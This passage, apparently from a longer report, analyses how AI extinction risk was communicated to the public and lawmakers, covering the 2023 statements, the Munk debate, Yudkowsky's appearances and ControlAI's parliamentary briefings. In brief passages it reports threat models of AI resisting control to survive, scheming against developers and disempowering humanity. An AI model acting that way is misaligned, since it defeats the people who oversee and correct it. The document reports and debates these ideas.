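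Officials noticed too. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded within days that his government was looking carefully at the risk. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the one-sentence statement in full in her annual address to the European Parliament. In November Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, where governments including those of the United States and China acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The statement was more useful to politicians than the pause letter because it was short enough to quote in full in a speech.

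It is much less clear that either document caused any of the policies that followed. Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) credited the Institute's letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk, and listed what had happened since: a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. But the EU had proposed that law in 2021. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had also met President Biden before the extinction statement came out, and Altman had already testified to the Senate. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were alarming politicians independently of any open letter.

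The letter did not bring about a pause. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected companies to stop working towards more powerful models.

### Why some Americans disagreed

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59% of Americans agreed with the extinction statement and 26% disagreed. To find out why people disagreed, it then recruited 1,101 Americans through Prolific, an online panel, and asked them to explain their answers. One researcher sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and a second reviewed and recoded them. An explanation could count towards several themes.

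| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The most common reason came partly from the wording. The Center had compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, presumably to show how serious it was, and many people disagreed with the comparison. Some of them might still have supported action on AI. Others brought up climate change, which the Center had left out. Among people younger than the median age, 43.3% named other priorities, compared with 27.8% of older people. Readers of the results disagreed about whether adding climate change would have helped or just annoyed a different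 group, and one pointed out that nobody had tested it.

Advocates had long worried that the public would laugh off the idea as science fiction, yet only about ten people gave that reason. The finding is encouraging for them, but Rethink Priorities warned that the explanations could be rationalisations. For example, a person who finds the idea silly may write that climate change is more urgent because that answer sounds more considered.

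One reader suspected that the real reason was social, and that people ask themselves whether "people like me" are concerned about AI. The reader said that "nerdy white men" did most of the talking about AI risk, so advocates should find more varied messengers. Rethink Priorities replied that an experiment could test this fairly easily, but that its data seemed to conflict with it. If male messengers were putting women off, women should be less worried than men, but in its surveys women were more supportive of a pause and of regulation, and more likely to expect harm from AI.

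The reply weakens the reader's theory without refuting it. Women may worry more about AI for reasons unrelated to the messengers, and might worry even more if they heard the warning from other women. The data on gender can't settle what the reader said about race or nerdiness. Rethink Priorities also did not compare the statement with and without its famous names, so its surveys cannot show how much the signatories added.

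### Two against two in Toronto

On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian public debate series, put the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" to a paying audience. Bengio and Tegmark spoke for it, and LeCun and Mitchell against. The four gave six-minute opening statements and short rebuttals, then argued freely for about 40 minutes before closing.

In an interview for The Hub before the debate, Tegmark described three ways AI could wipe people out. An AI system might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with ours, much as people have destroyed species by cutting down forests for money. Somebody might use an obedient system to kill as many people as possible. Or companies, armies and governments that hand their decisions to AI might outcompete those that don't, until people no longer control anything and the economy no longer needs them. Bengio put misuse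 first in his own interview. He also argued from instrumental convergence that even a machine without malice might resist control to survive and reach its goal. He said he didn't know whether such systems were three years away or thirty, and that work on the problem should start either way.

LeCun expected AI to surpass human intelligence eventually but regarded safety as an engineering problem, like making jet engines reliable. Nobody could have made a turbojet safe in 1930, he said, because it didn't exist yet. He expected engineers to build AI gradually, give it no desire to dominate, and not build it if they couldn't make it safe. At the debate, he argued that criminals might have AI but "many more good guys" would have better AI, according to the Canadian Press report *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio to focus on safer uses of AI*, published by iNFOnews.ca.

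Mitchell rejected the premise that such machines were coming in the foreseeable future. She called it a fallacy to imagine a machine that was smarter than people in every respect but lacked a common-sense understanding of them. She also thought society had too many layers of protection for any one technology to destroy it, and that talk of extinction took attention away from disinformation and bias. In her interview she cited, as an example of exaggeration, press reports that GPT-4 had hired a worker online and lied to get past a test meant to block bots. Mitchell had looked into the story and found that a person had suggested the idea and typed everything in.

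The four speakers were often arguing about different questions. LeCun thought there was no existential threat because engineers would deal with it, while Bengio and Tegmark thought engineers would do so only if they first admitted the threat existed. One AI safety researcher who watched compared this to asking whether fire threatens a city. A resident may say no because the fire brigade is good, but the fire chief has to think about fire all day. The researcher also complained that all four kept discussing how soon powerful AI would arrive and what governments should do, neither of which was in the motion.

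Viewers disagreed about the speakers' manner, largely according to what they already believed. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, von Wendt (2023) admitted to being heavily biased towards the motion. He found Bengio and Tegmark polite and Mitchell arrogant, particularly when she called their fears "ungrounded speculations". He suspected that her bluntness had helped LeCun, who attacked nobody and seemed to occupy the middle ground. A sceptic who replied to von Wendt thought Mitchell had been perfectly polite, if underprepared. The sceptic considered Bengio the best of the four, because he was calm and open about his uncertainty, and Tegmark the weakest, because he appealed to authority, used terms like "alignment" that outsiders wouldn't follow, and kept asking his opponents for probabilities, a poor move that "looks very annoying to outsiders".

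Even a sympathetic viewer could get the substance wrong. Von Wendt reported that Bengio had put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 10% to 50%. Bengio wrote in to say that the range was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

### What the vote can show

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. When asked, 92% said they might change their minds. The final vote was 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

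The page for the second vote failed to load, so the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, asked for a show of hands and said that ticket holders would receive a ballot by email. He provisionally called the result a draw, according to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the recording. Von Wendt counted the hands visible behind the stage and got almost a tie. He also saw an early result of 61%, which the organisers later replaced with 64%. Nobody has said how many people returned the ballot, and one attendee expected far fewer votes than at the start. The people who answered the email were not a random sample, but even if 500 people picked at random had answered, chance alone could have moved the result by about four points in either direction.

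As another reader pointed out, a small shift towards the minority would be likely even with a perfect count, because the majority has more people to lose. If 9% of each side had switched, the motion would have lost about six points and gained three, ending at 64%, the official result. Three points is the net change, so Munk Debates (2023) was too hasty in reporting that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. The number who did could have been several times larger. The vote is also very weak evidence of how the public would respond to the same arguments, because the audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject and there was no comparison group.

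The debate gives a reason to expect authority to persuade less when somebody contests it on stage. The extinction statement gave readers the simple cue that the people who built modern AI were worried. In Toronto, two winners of the Turing Award disagreed about whether the danger was real. Listeners who wanted to defer to the experts had to choose between them, either by weighing the arguments or by relying on other cues, such as who seemed calm or which side sounded more like common sense. Mitchell's reminder that people have always feared new technology needed no explanation, whereas Bengio had to explain self-preservation as a step towards other goals.

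A debate with two speakers on each side also hides how many experts hold each view. The Center had shown that hundreds of prominent people shared Bengio's concern, but it had not counted those who agreed with LeCun. The public could not learn from the statement or the debate what most researchers thought, because that requires a survey.

### The fear of crying wolf

In 2023, some people who feared AI were uneasy about their campaign's success, and one writer warned that it might have been "too successful too soon". News coverage gave the impression that disaster was a few years away, but the writer thought dangerous AI was more likely to be over a decade off. If so, people in 2028 would remember that famous scientists and politicians had predicted an extinction that hadn't happened, and they would stop listening just as the danger became real. The writer advised advocates to say openly that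 they didn't know when such AI would arrive, and to avoid antagonising researchers who worked on AI's present harms, since those researchers might seem to have been right. Others replied that AI would keep producing impressive results, so few people would think the alarm had been foolish. Still others thought those results would make AI seem useful and harmless, and the warnings easier to dismiss.

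Three and a half years later, the first reply has held up best. AI has advanced so quickly that the subject seems more urgent than it did in 2023, and far more people inside the companies have signed warnings. Before the debate, LeCun bet that the current kind of language model would disappear within five years. The bet runs until mid-2028, but language models still dominate the field, and his prediction looks worse than most of his opponents'.

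The writer was partly right about the risk, though. Tegmark had told The Hub that many people expected superhuman intelligence in two years, "or maybe even next year", and both dates passed without it. Political interest also cooled for a time. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the American vice president, J. D. Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. His reasons had more to do with economic competition than with failed predictions, so this was not quite the backlash the writer had feared. Polls from 2026, discussed alongside Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, are a better guide to how the public responded.

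### Adding celebrities and politicians

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement on superintelligence that combined features of both earlier efforts. It was only 30 words long, but it demanded a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, this time alongside Prince Harry and Meghan, the musician will.i.am, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the 2023 sentence about risk, did not sign this statement, which would have required them to give up a goal their companies were pursuing.

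The signatories claimed both that superintelligence would be dangerous and that the public should have a say. A musician's signature is no evidence of the danger, and if the Institute had claimed only that, the new names would clearly have substituted fame for reasons. But Bannon and Rice know no less than Hinton does about whether the public should have a say, and their agreement shows that the demand appeals to people who agree on little else.

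## Eliezer Yudkowsky as a public speaker

In 2023, while the Center for AI Safety was collecting signatures from famous people, Eliezer Yudkowsky was arguing the case about AI risk himself in interviews that ran for hours. He had warned about superintelligence for two decades and knew the arguments as well as anyone. But many people who shared his conclusions thought he explained them badly to strangers, and in 2026 one of these people publicly asked him to stop.

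### The interviews of 2023

Yudkowsky's first interview to reach a wide audience was in February, on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, where he said he could hear "the last winds start to blow". The episode spread widely enough that LessWrong carried a full transcript. Over the next three months he appeared on the podcasts of Lex Fridman and Dwarkesh Patel, gave a short talk at TED, and went on the economics podcast EconTalk. He told Patel he had heard that ordinary people were more willing than his earlier audiences to consider that building such AI was a mistake and that the world should not do it.

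Fridman's interview with Yudkowsky lasted almost three and a half hours. Yudkowsky wanted him to imagine being a fast-thinking human shut in a box in a world of much slower aliens, to picture a superintelligence's position relative to people. Fridman hesitated and changed the subject, and Yudkowsky kept steering him back. A sympathetic listener found the exchange "pretty painful" and thought Yudkowsky should have offered Fridman a few answers to choose from. Others complained that Yudkowsky assumed too much knowledge. One said he had not properly explained instrumental convergence, so newcomers would think something unusual had to go wrong before an AI came into conflict with people.

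The interview did get Yudkowsky's argument across to some newcomers. One of Fridman's regular listeners, who knew little of Yudkowsky's work, wrote a long reply to the thought experiment. The listener objected that it treated AI as alien, even though companies train AI on an enormous amount of human writing, and said a fairer comparison would put the fast thinker in a world of slower humans, whom he would have no wish to kill. The listener was unconvinced but had understood the argument well enough to find the premise that most needed defending.

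In *Culture War Roundup for the week of May 8, 2023* (2023), a discussion thread on the forum The Motte, a listener who was "mostly convinced" by Yudkowsky called his EconTalk interview a train wreck. The host, Russ Roberts, had opened with an easy question about why AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky replied by asking Roberts to explain why it wouldn't, so that he could find the holes in the explanation. The listener thought this wasted a huge audience and would make Yudkowsky look like a crank to anyone hearing him for the first time. He suggested that Yudkowsky prepare a five-minute case without jargon and practise it on people who knew no mathematics or programming. He thought the Patel interview had gone much better, mainly because Patel knew the subject and asked better questions.

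Yudkowsky's method on EconTalk, finding out the other person's objection and answering it, makes more sense in private. The AI researchers Vael Gates interviewed had many different reasons for doubting the danger, and someone talking to one of them would do well to find out which reason mattered to that person. On a podcast, the speaker answers only the host's objection, and thousands of listeners with other objections hear nothing about theirs. Another participant in the thread complained that Yudkowsky's argument lacked specifics and left everyone else to prove him wrong, a problem that rehearsal would not fix.

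### The TED talk and the charge of polarisation

The TED talk should have avoided some of these problems because it was short and had no host to derail it, and because TED coaches its speakers, though Yudkowsky had only a few days to prepare. One admirer, who credited Yudkowsky with bringing him into the field, thought the talk was much better than his other appearances but "still terrible". He worried that Yudkowsky was polarising the issue by making people want to find reasons to disagree, and said Yudkowsky should improve quickly or step aside.

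Another viewer pointed out that the audience laughed uncomfortably but also gave the talk an enthusiastic standing ovation. This viewer thought people had seen Yudkowsky as a scientist warning of a disaster, and nobody expects such a scientist to be a skilled performer. A smoother speaker, in this view, might have raised the status of the ideas but would also have given the audience more reason to suspect an ulterior motive. The admirer partly conceded, deciding that Yudkowsky's real fault elsewhere was condescension, which the talk had mostly avoided, and that sounding unpolished might be fine.

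The evidence for polarisation was thin. The admirer had often heard commentators on the other side mention Yudkowsky with irritation, but had not heard them speak that way about Hinton or Tegmark. However, the admirer acknowledged that Yudkowsky was the loudest voice. He was also telling people that they would almost certainly die, which Hinton and Tegmark were not. That prediction might have angered people just as much coming from a charming speaker. A third viewer, by contrast, thought Yudkowsky was better than Hinton at avoiding party politics.

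People continued to complain after 2023 that Yudkowsky was unclear. When he went on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast in late 2025, after his book came out, one supporter called it close to the ideal interview for outsiders, because Klein was sceptical, well prepared and able to keep him moving. Many comments on the video still called Yudkowsky confusing and too fond of metaphors, though one person reported that his girlfriend's boss had started with no opinion and come away convinced. These reports can't establish the average effect, because people who comment on a three-hour interview are unusual and those who stop watching after ten minutes are unlikely to comment. They do suggest that the interviewer matters a good deal, since Yudkowsky did best with hosts who supplied the structure he left out.

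### The $10,000 debate

Liron Shapira hosts *Doom Debates*, an online show about the danger of extinction from AI. On 1 May 2026 he announced that Yudkowsky would debate an anonymous challenger who claimed to direct an AI lab and had put $10,000 in escrow for him. Shapira (2026), in *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?*, denied that this was a "cash grab", saying that Yudkowsky's time was worth far more and that the money was a threshold that let a stranger prove he seriously wanted a debate. Shapira also said the event would run on his personal channel, not *Doom Debates*, but most people who discussed it afterwards ignored the distinction.

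The challenger interrupted, shouted and swore instead of debating normally. He told people to ask an AI system why the writer Nassim Taleb thought Yudkowsky was an idiot. One listener concluded that the challenger had arranged the payment as part of a legal manoeuvre to restrict what Yudkowsky said about AI on grounds of "trade libel". Yudkowsky wore a steampunk outfit, a mock-Victorian science-fiction costume with goggles and a hat. In the follow-up episode of *Doom Debates!* a week later, Shapira spent six minutes on why Yudkowsky had worn it. He also covered Yudkowsky's wish for a second round.

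The costume seems to have affected how people judged the whole event. One essayist thought it showed that Yudkowsky had not taken the debate seriously. A reader who had only listened to the audio had nearly the opposite impression, that the challenger had arrived with prepared nicknames and few facts, while Yudkowsky could have had a real conversation "silly hats and all". That reader already sympathised with Yudkowsky, so the difference may have little to do with whether they saw the video. Playing the same recording with and without video would be an easy way to measure how much his appearance matters.

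### The argument of "Please Be Serious"

The LessWrong post *Please Be Serious* used the debate to argue that Yudkowsky should give up all public appearances. Its author fears extinction from AI, thanks Yudkowsky for helping to build the field, and wants him to keep writing.

The author argues that respected public figures are choosy about whom they appear with, because a good reputation is valuable and taking part in a farce damages it. Yudkowsky's reputation also affects other people, since many viewers will judge everyone who worries about AI by him. The author adds that Yudkowsky's clothes make matters worse. Politicians and lawyers dress formally because they depend on public approval, and an audience will be less willing to listen to someone dressed like a "steam-punk villain".

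The author then argues that Yudkowsky has nothing to offset this. A speaker with brilliant credentials and great charm might get away with a strange hat, but Yudkowsky did not finish high school and is "not a very charismatic speaker". As evidence of the damage, the author mentions press coverage of Yudkowsky's fashion sense and a poll on a Reddit forum. The last premise is that it would be better for Yudkowsky to stick to writing and let somebody more charismatic who knows his arguments do the talking. The author suggests Nate Soares, MIRI's president.

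The post also quotes Yudkowsky as writing that if the matter ever began to look like one of life and death, he might change his ways, or "more likely simply withdraw from public view". The author takes this as the fatalism of someone who thinks humanity is doomed and so sees no point in protecting his reputation. It is at least as plausible that Yudkowsky doubts his presentation makes much difference. He also names withdrawal as the likelier response, which is what the post asks of him. He and the author may therefore disagree mostly about how much his presentation matters.

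Even if everything the post says about Yudkowsky's clothes is true, the obvious remedy is for him to wear different ones. To argue that he should stop appearing, the author needs to show that Yudkowsky does more harm than good even when he dresses normally. The author does claim that each appearance "actually hurts our cause", but most of the post's evidence is about the costume and the choice of opponent. In the later discussion, the author retreated to asking that Yudkowsky at least take his appearances more seriously, which is much easier to defend. One person who otherwise disagreed with the post agreed that he should probably avoid anonymous opponents.

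The $10,000 fee may also have been a bigger mistake than the goggles. In 2023 a participant in the *Culture War Roundup for the week of May 8, 2023* had already called the whole campaign a grift to attract wealthy donors. Charging for an hour of being shouted at looks like evidence of that, and only people who hear Shapira's explanation will learn that the fee was meant to screen out time-wasters.

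### Replies to the post

Some readers rejected the description of Yudkowsky. One argued that founding a large AI nonprofit and writing a well-known book are far more selective credentials than a college degree, and guessed that he would rate in the top tenth of the population for public speaking. The same reader thought he did useful work whenever he explained the basic ideas to people who hadn't heard them, and knew of nobody who did it clearly better. This answers the point about credentials better than the one about charisma, because an audience can be told in one sentence that he wrote a well-known book but will judge his charisma from the talk itself.

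In another reply, a reader compared Yudkowsky with Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement. Stallman was famously odd, but the movement also had respectable intellectuals who appeared in public at the same time. The reader thought each kind of speaker attracted people the other would miss, with men in suits winning over those who trust them and Yudkowsky giving "outliers" somewhere to start. The author replied that most of the public knows little about AI safety, so appealing to them made more sense than appealing to steampunk enthusiasts.

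The history of free software partly supports both of them. Stallman's uncompromising manner drew in committed programmers, but in 1998 some of his allies began to promote the name "open source", largely because they thought his moral and confrontational style put businesses off. The conventional speakers prospered partly by separating themselves from him. Free software also had a product. A company could run Stallman's code without liking or believing him, whereas someone listening to Yudkowsky gets only a warning and has to decide how far to trust it. Sending different speakers to different audiences also works only if each audience hears only its own speaker. The author worried that an opponent could show the video to anyone, years later, as proof that Yudkowsky was an "unqualified grifter".

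The reader who brought up Stallman also claimed that the people Yudkowsky attracts have been unusually effective at spreading his ideas. Researchers who credit him with their careers lend this some support. His dress has even become a badge among admirers. *The Hats of LessOnline* is a mock-scientific study of four golden hats, two of them labelled "Eliezer's Hat", that were passed around at a gathering of LessWrong readers. But affection for the hat among people who already agree with him does not show that it recruited them. Many came to Yudkowsky through his essays or his Harry Potter fan fiction, and the post did not object to his writing.

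A third group thought odd clothes might help. One reader suspected that people are tired of a "professionalized elite" trained to make bad ideas sound convincing, so someone who looks casual or a bit cheap might seem more honest. The reader admitted to having no proof. The author, who comes from Florida, replied that people there would forgive casual dress but find this outfit distracting. The two were talking about different things, since brass goggles, unlike an old sweater, plainly show that the wearer has thought about his image.

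Others cared more about Yudkowsky's freedom than about his effectiveness. One called it authoritarian to tell people how to dress. Another agreed that normal clothes would help a little, and would insist on them for a meeting with the president, but thought the gain from an unimportant debate with 17,000 views was too small to justify a rule against "harmless fun". That argument is reasonable for an audience of that size, since even if the costume put off one viewer in twenty who would otherwise have listened, it lost only 850 people. The argument is weaker for an interview with millions of viewers, or if journalists choose photographs of the costume, as the author said one newspaper had done with a sparkly hat.

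In August 2026, Yudkowsky debated Geoffrey Irving, who had worked as a researcher at several AI labs, at a conference on alignment theory. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky introduced himself as a "well-known Harry Potter fan fiction author", to cheers. He then proposed that each of them state beliefs the other might reject, while the other raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky began with the claim that aligning a superintelligence is beyond the reach of current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Within about a minute, the audience learned where the two men differed. Yudkowsky had also tried to draw out the other person's view on EconTalk, but the approach failed there. It worked here because Irving and the audience already knew the subject.

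### What the forum poll measured

The post's only numbers came from a poll on whether people should take Yudkowsky seriously, held on a Reddit forum for fans of Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster who has also warned about AI. Of 571 voters, 300 (52.5%) chose "No". One reader put the share who took Yudkowsky seriously at 45%, or about 257 people. If that figure is exact, about 14 voters chose neither yes nor no.

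The reader thought 45% was a good result for someone with a surprising and alarming conclusion. The author disagreed, because the question was about taking Yudkowsky seriously, not agreeing with him. For example, the author takes the Christian philosopher William Lane Craig fairly seriously but rejects his arguments for God. Some voters probably drew the same distinction, but others may have thought extinction by AI was absurd and marked down anyone who predicted it. Hovland and Weiss's students also had trouble separating their opinion of a source from their opinion of its claims.

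More importantly, the poll has no baseline, so the same 300 votes for "No" could have resulted whether Yudkowsky won many voters over or drove many away. If only 100 of the 571 voters would have taken a warning like his seriously before they had ever heard him, then as many as 171 more came to do so, and he was remarkably persuasive. If 400 would have taken it seriously beforehand, he drove at least 129 of them away.

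A forum vote on another speaker, such as Soares or Hinton, would also help. Yudkowsky's result would look poor if 70% of voters had taken that speaker seriously, and good if only 30% had. But unless both speakers had made the same claims, the comparison wouldn't separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the message.

The voters were members of one forum who saw the poll and chose to answer it, so they were not a random sample, and many would already have known of Yudkowsky because Harris had interviewed him in 2018. Even in a random sample of that size, 52.5% would have been too close to half to show that a majority was against him. By the author's account, the poll also came before much of the press scrutiny, and so before the steampunk debate, which means the votes were not a reaction to the costume. The author called the poll "the best evidence we have" of whether Yudkowsky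 persuades a general audience, which may be true, but only because the other evidence is anecdotal.

### Research on looks and dress

*What Is Beautiful Is Good, But…* (Eagly, Ashmore and colleagues, 1991) combined many experiments in which people judged strangers by their photographs or appearance. Attractive people were rated 0.46 standard deviations higher on intellectual competence, which means that a randomly chosen attractive person would be rated above a randomly chosen unattractive one about 63% of the time. The effect on perceived integrity was only 0.13 standard deviations.

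The pattern is less simple for scientists. *Facial Appearance Affects Science Communication* (Gheorghiu, Callan and Skylark, 2017) found that people were more interested in the work of attractive scientists but expected it to be of lower quality. Looking competent and moral increased both interest and expected quality. When people read real science news, they rated the research more highly if it was paired with the face of someone who looked like a good scientist. *Please Be Serious* warns about this effect, in which the same findings seem weaker because of who appears next to them.

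Clothes can have a similar influence. Oh, Shafir and Todorov (2020), in *Economic Status Cues from Clothes Affect Perceived Competence from Faces*, showed people the same faces above clothing that looked slightly richer or poorer. The richer clothes made the faces seem more competent, even when people saw them for only about an eighth of a second or had been told to ignore the clothing. But these were ordinary shirts and jackets, and the viewers had no other information about the people wearing them. Someone who listens to Yudkowsky for an hour has much more evidence about his ability.

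The best support for his defenders is *The Red Sneakers Effect* (2014), in which Bellezza, Gino and Keinan found that breaking a dress code can make a person seem more competent and of higher status, because it suggests that they are free to ignore what others think. The effect disappeared when observers did not know the setting, when the person seemed to have broken the code by accident, and when the occasion had no code to break. A LessWrong reader who knows Yudkowsky's history may therefore see his outfit as confident and original, while newcomers, whom he most needs to reach through mass media, may find it merely strange.

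None of these studies tested a costume, or a speaker predicting the end of the world. A simple experiment could test both. Yudkowsky could record the same ten-minute talk twice, once in a plain jacket and once in the steampunk outfit, and Soares could record the same script in a plain jacket. Researchers would show each viewer one of the three videos at random, then ask how likely the danger seemed, how competent and honest the speaker seemed, and whether they would watch more. If about half of viewers accept the claim, researchers would need roughly 1,600 people per video to reliably detect a five-percentage-point difference between any two. Comparing the two videos of Yudkowsky would show how much the clothes matter, and comparing him with Soares would test the post's more serious claim, that someone else should speak instead.

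## Briefing lawmakers in plain terms

Since late 2024, staff from ControlAI, a nonprofit campaign group, have been meeting British legislators one at a time, telling them that AI could cause human extinction, and asking them to sign a statement about it. The staff are the kind of advocates *Please Be Serious* called for, well dressed and careful about their audience, but their message is almost as alarming as Yudkowsky's.

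### How ControlAI runs a meeting

ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament. Leticia García Martínez, who leads the briefings, first looked for legislators with a known interest in AI, but this was slow, and cold approaches worked better than she expected. According to García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, legislators who didn't reply usually had full inboxes, so the campaigners kept writing to them. Nobody got angry, and some people thanked them. The campaigners also tried to end each meeting by asking which colleague might be interested. By mid-May 2025 they had briefed more than 70 legislators, about a third from the House of Commons, a third from the House of Lords, and a third from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

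García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the lawmakers briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for small tasks. One staffer thought it was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, so a 45-minute briefing with room for "silly questions" was useful.

The campaigners begin with the 2023 extinction statement, hand over the list of signatories, and explain who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are. García Martínez found that opening instead with a bare claim that AI poses an extinction risk prompts the question "How so?", which an unknown campaigner lacks the standing to answer convincingly. The legislator reads the list, sometimes remarking that even Bill Gates signed. If the names surprise the legislator, García Martínez admits to having had the same reaction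 and wondered why the signatories were concerned, which leads into the explanation.

Campaigners explain AI risk to lawmakers without jargon. They say that developers "grow" an AI system from data rather than writing it line by line like ordinary software, and understand little of what results. Meanwhile, companies are making these systems more able to act on their own. The campaigners cite experiments in which AI models schemed against their developers. They also point out that engineers must show a bridge or an aircraft is safe before the public uses it, and ask why AI should be different. They bring press articles, which legislators often ask to keep, and a YouGov poll in which 87% of British respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

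ControlAI uses famous names to get legislators to listen, then spends the rest of the meeting on reasons they can weigh. García Martínez wants legislators to be able to defend their support in their own words, since they can't tell a constituent that "it was a compelling pitch from nice people." Some legislators have since raised superintelligence in debates and newspaper articles, which suggests that they took in more than the names.

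The pitch also relies on warnings from the leaders of companies that ControlAI wants to stop. One forum commenter argued to an advocate who used the same talking point that company leaders had made the advocate's job "FAR easier" by acknowledging the risk. When legislators suspect these leaders of hype, the campaigners point to Hinton and to employees who were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to speak out.

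The advice on manner is conventional: learn people's names, speak slowly, wear a suit, and accept the coffee even if time is short. But García Martínez's 2026 update, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, warns against performing. García Martínez writes that in a building full of lobbyists, "confidence is cheap and often suspect", and that campaigners do better to know the details and admit the limits of their expertise.

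### How many lawmakers signed

ControlAI's statement reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI. It contrasts useful specialised AI with superintelligent systems, which it says "would compromise national and global security". It then asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI.

When the campaigners first shared the text, several MPs and staffers told them that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The campaigners kept the word, and about one in three of the first 70 legislators signed. The first ten supporters were the hardest to get. García Martínez reports that growth sped up after 40 or 50, because supporters introduced colleagues and more constituents wrote to their MPs.

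lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster. The two people who wrote it belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest. In August, *Superintelligent AI*, the front page of ControlAI's website, still put the number at "over 125". It also claimed more than 30 supporters in the Canadian parliament and more than 400 lawmakers briefed across four countries.

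These numbers disprove the early advice that nobody would sign, but they are much weaker evidence that blunt wording helped. By lgonza's count, 48.5% of the legislators who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. With about 160 meetings, that is at most about 80 signatures, so 40 or more of the 125 supporters must have signed without a briefing or before one began. The success rate also rose from one in three to nearly one in two, although the campaigners used the word "extinction" throughout. Colleagues' names on the list, a better-practised pitch and a year of startling news about AI could all have contributed.

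To judge whether 125 is a lot, lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranked it at or near the top for speed, considering that it had about three people working on an unfamiliar issue. ControlAI signed up about 46 MPs in sixteen months, while the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 in about a year. But the People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and Boris Johnson's early support. None of the eight campaigns concerned AI, and nobody has compared ControlAI's results with those of a group that briefed similar legislators about, say, fraud or cyberattacks without mentioning extinction.

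ControlAI could make part of that comparison itself. García Martínez recommends keeping about 80% of a pitch constant and testing new material in the rest. If the campaigners chose between two openings at random and published how many legislators signed after each, outsiders would learn far more than they can from a running total of signatures. Nearly all the evidence now comes from the campaign or its allies, and the legislators had already agreed to a meeting.

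Signing the statement also commits a lawmaker to little. The opening sentence is true even if AI is harmless, because it only reports what other people have said, and in the closing sentence signatories ask ministers to do something they had already promised. Only the sentence about security commits signatories to a view of superintelligence, and that view is much weaker than a prediction of extinction. lgonza classes the statement as a high commitment, which seems too generous, since many opposition members could sign it without any political risk.

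In September 2026, over 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked for more in a letter urging the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on building superintelligence in Britain and to seek an international agreement (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill for such a ban three days earlier. The government said the bill was not the right approach, and Ten Minute Rule bills like his rarely become law without government help. Still, the Labour members who signed the letter were asking for something their own government had not promised, so their signatures are better evidence of conviction than the earlier ones.

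### Soares's argument for courage

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks most advocates in politics are far too timid. In his 2025 MIRI essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he gives two reasons why softening the message backfires.

Listeners take social cues from the speaker, so they will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to see an obvious and serious threat if the speaker treats it as one. Soares suggests asking dismissive people what they think they know that the Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies don't.

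People also notice when a request does not fit the fear behind it. Soares's example is SB 1047, a California bill that he describes as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it in 2024. A friend who had helped draft it concluded that a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares writes that such a mismatch seems "fishy" to a listener. He concluded that politicians had mistaken the bill for ordinary regulation of a young industry, because people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports.

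Soares admits that he and his friend each read the veto as support for what they already thought. His evidence that politicians had misunderstood is also indirect, since he quotes Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance, neither of whom had a vote in California, complaining that regulation would help China or entrench big companies. The governor, Gavin Newsom, objected partly that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public false reassurance, which fits neither Soares's explanation nor his friend's well.

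ControlAI's record partly supports Soares, since legislators did sign a statement that mentioned extinction. But it counts against his point that a modest request makes such a warning seem insincere. ControlAI at first asked only for "binding regulation", and moved on to a ban once legislators knew the subject better. If the modest request had undermined the warning, fewer legislators would likely have signed.

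Soares also describes a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied, "my worries are much bigger than that", and described AI that improves itself and wipes out humanity, starting in perhaps three years. The story shows that the guests had misjudged the official, but not that blunt speech persuades people, because the official already agreed with Soares.

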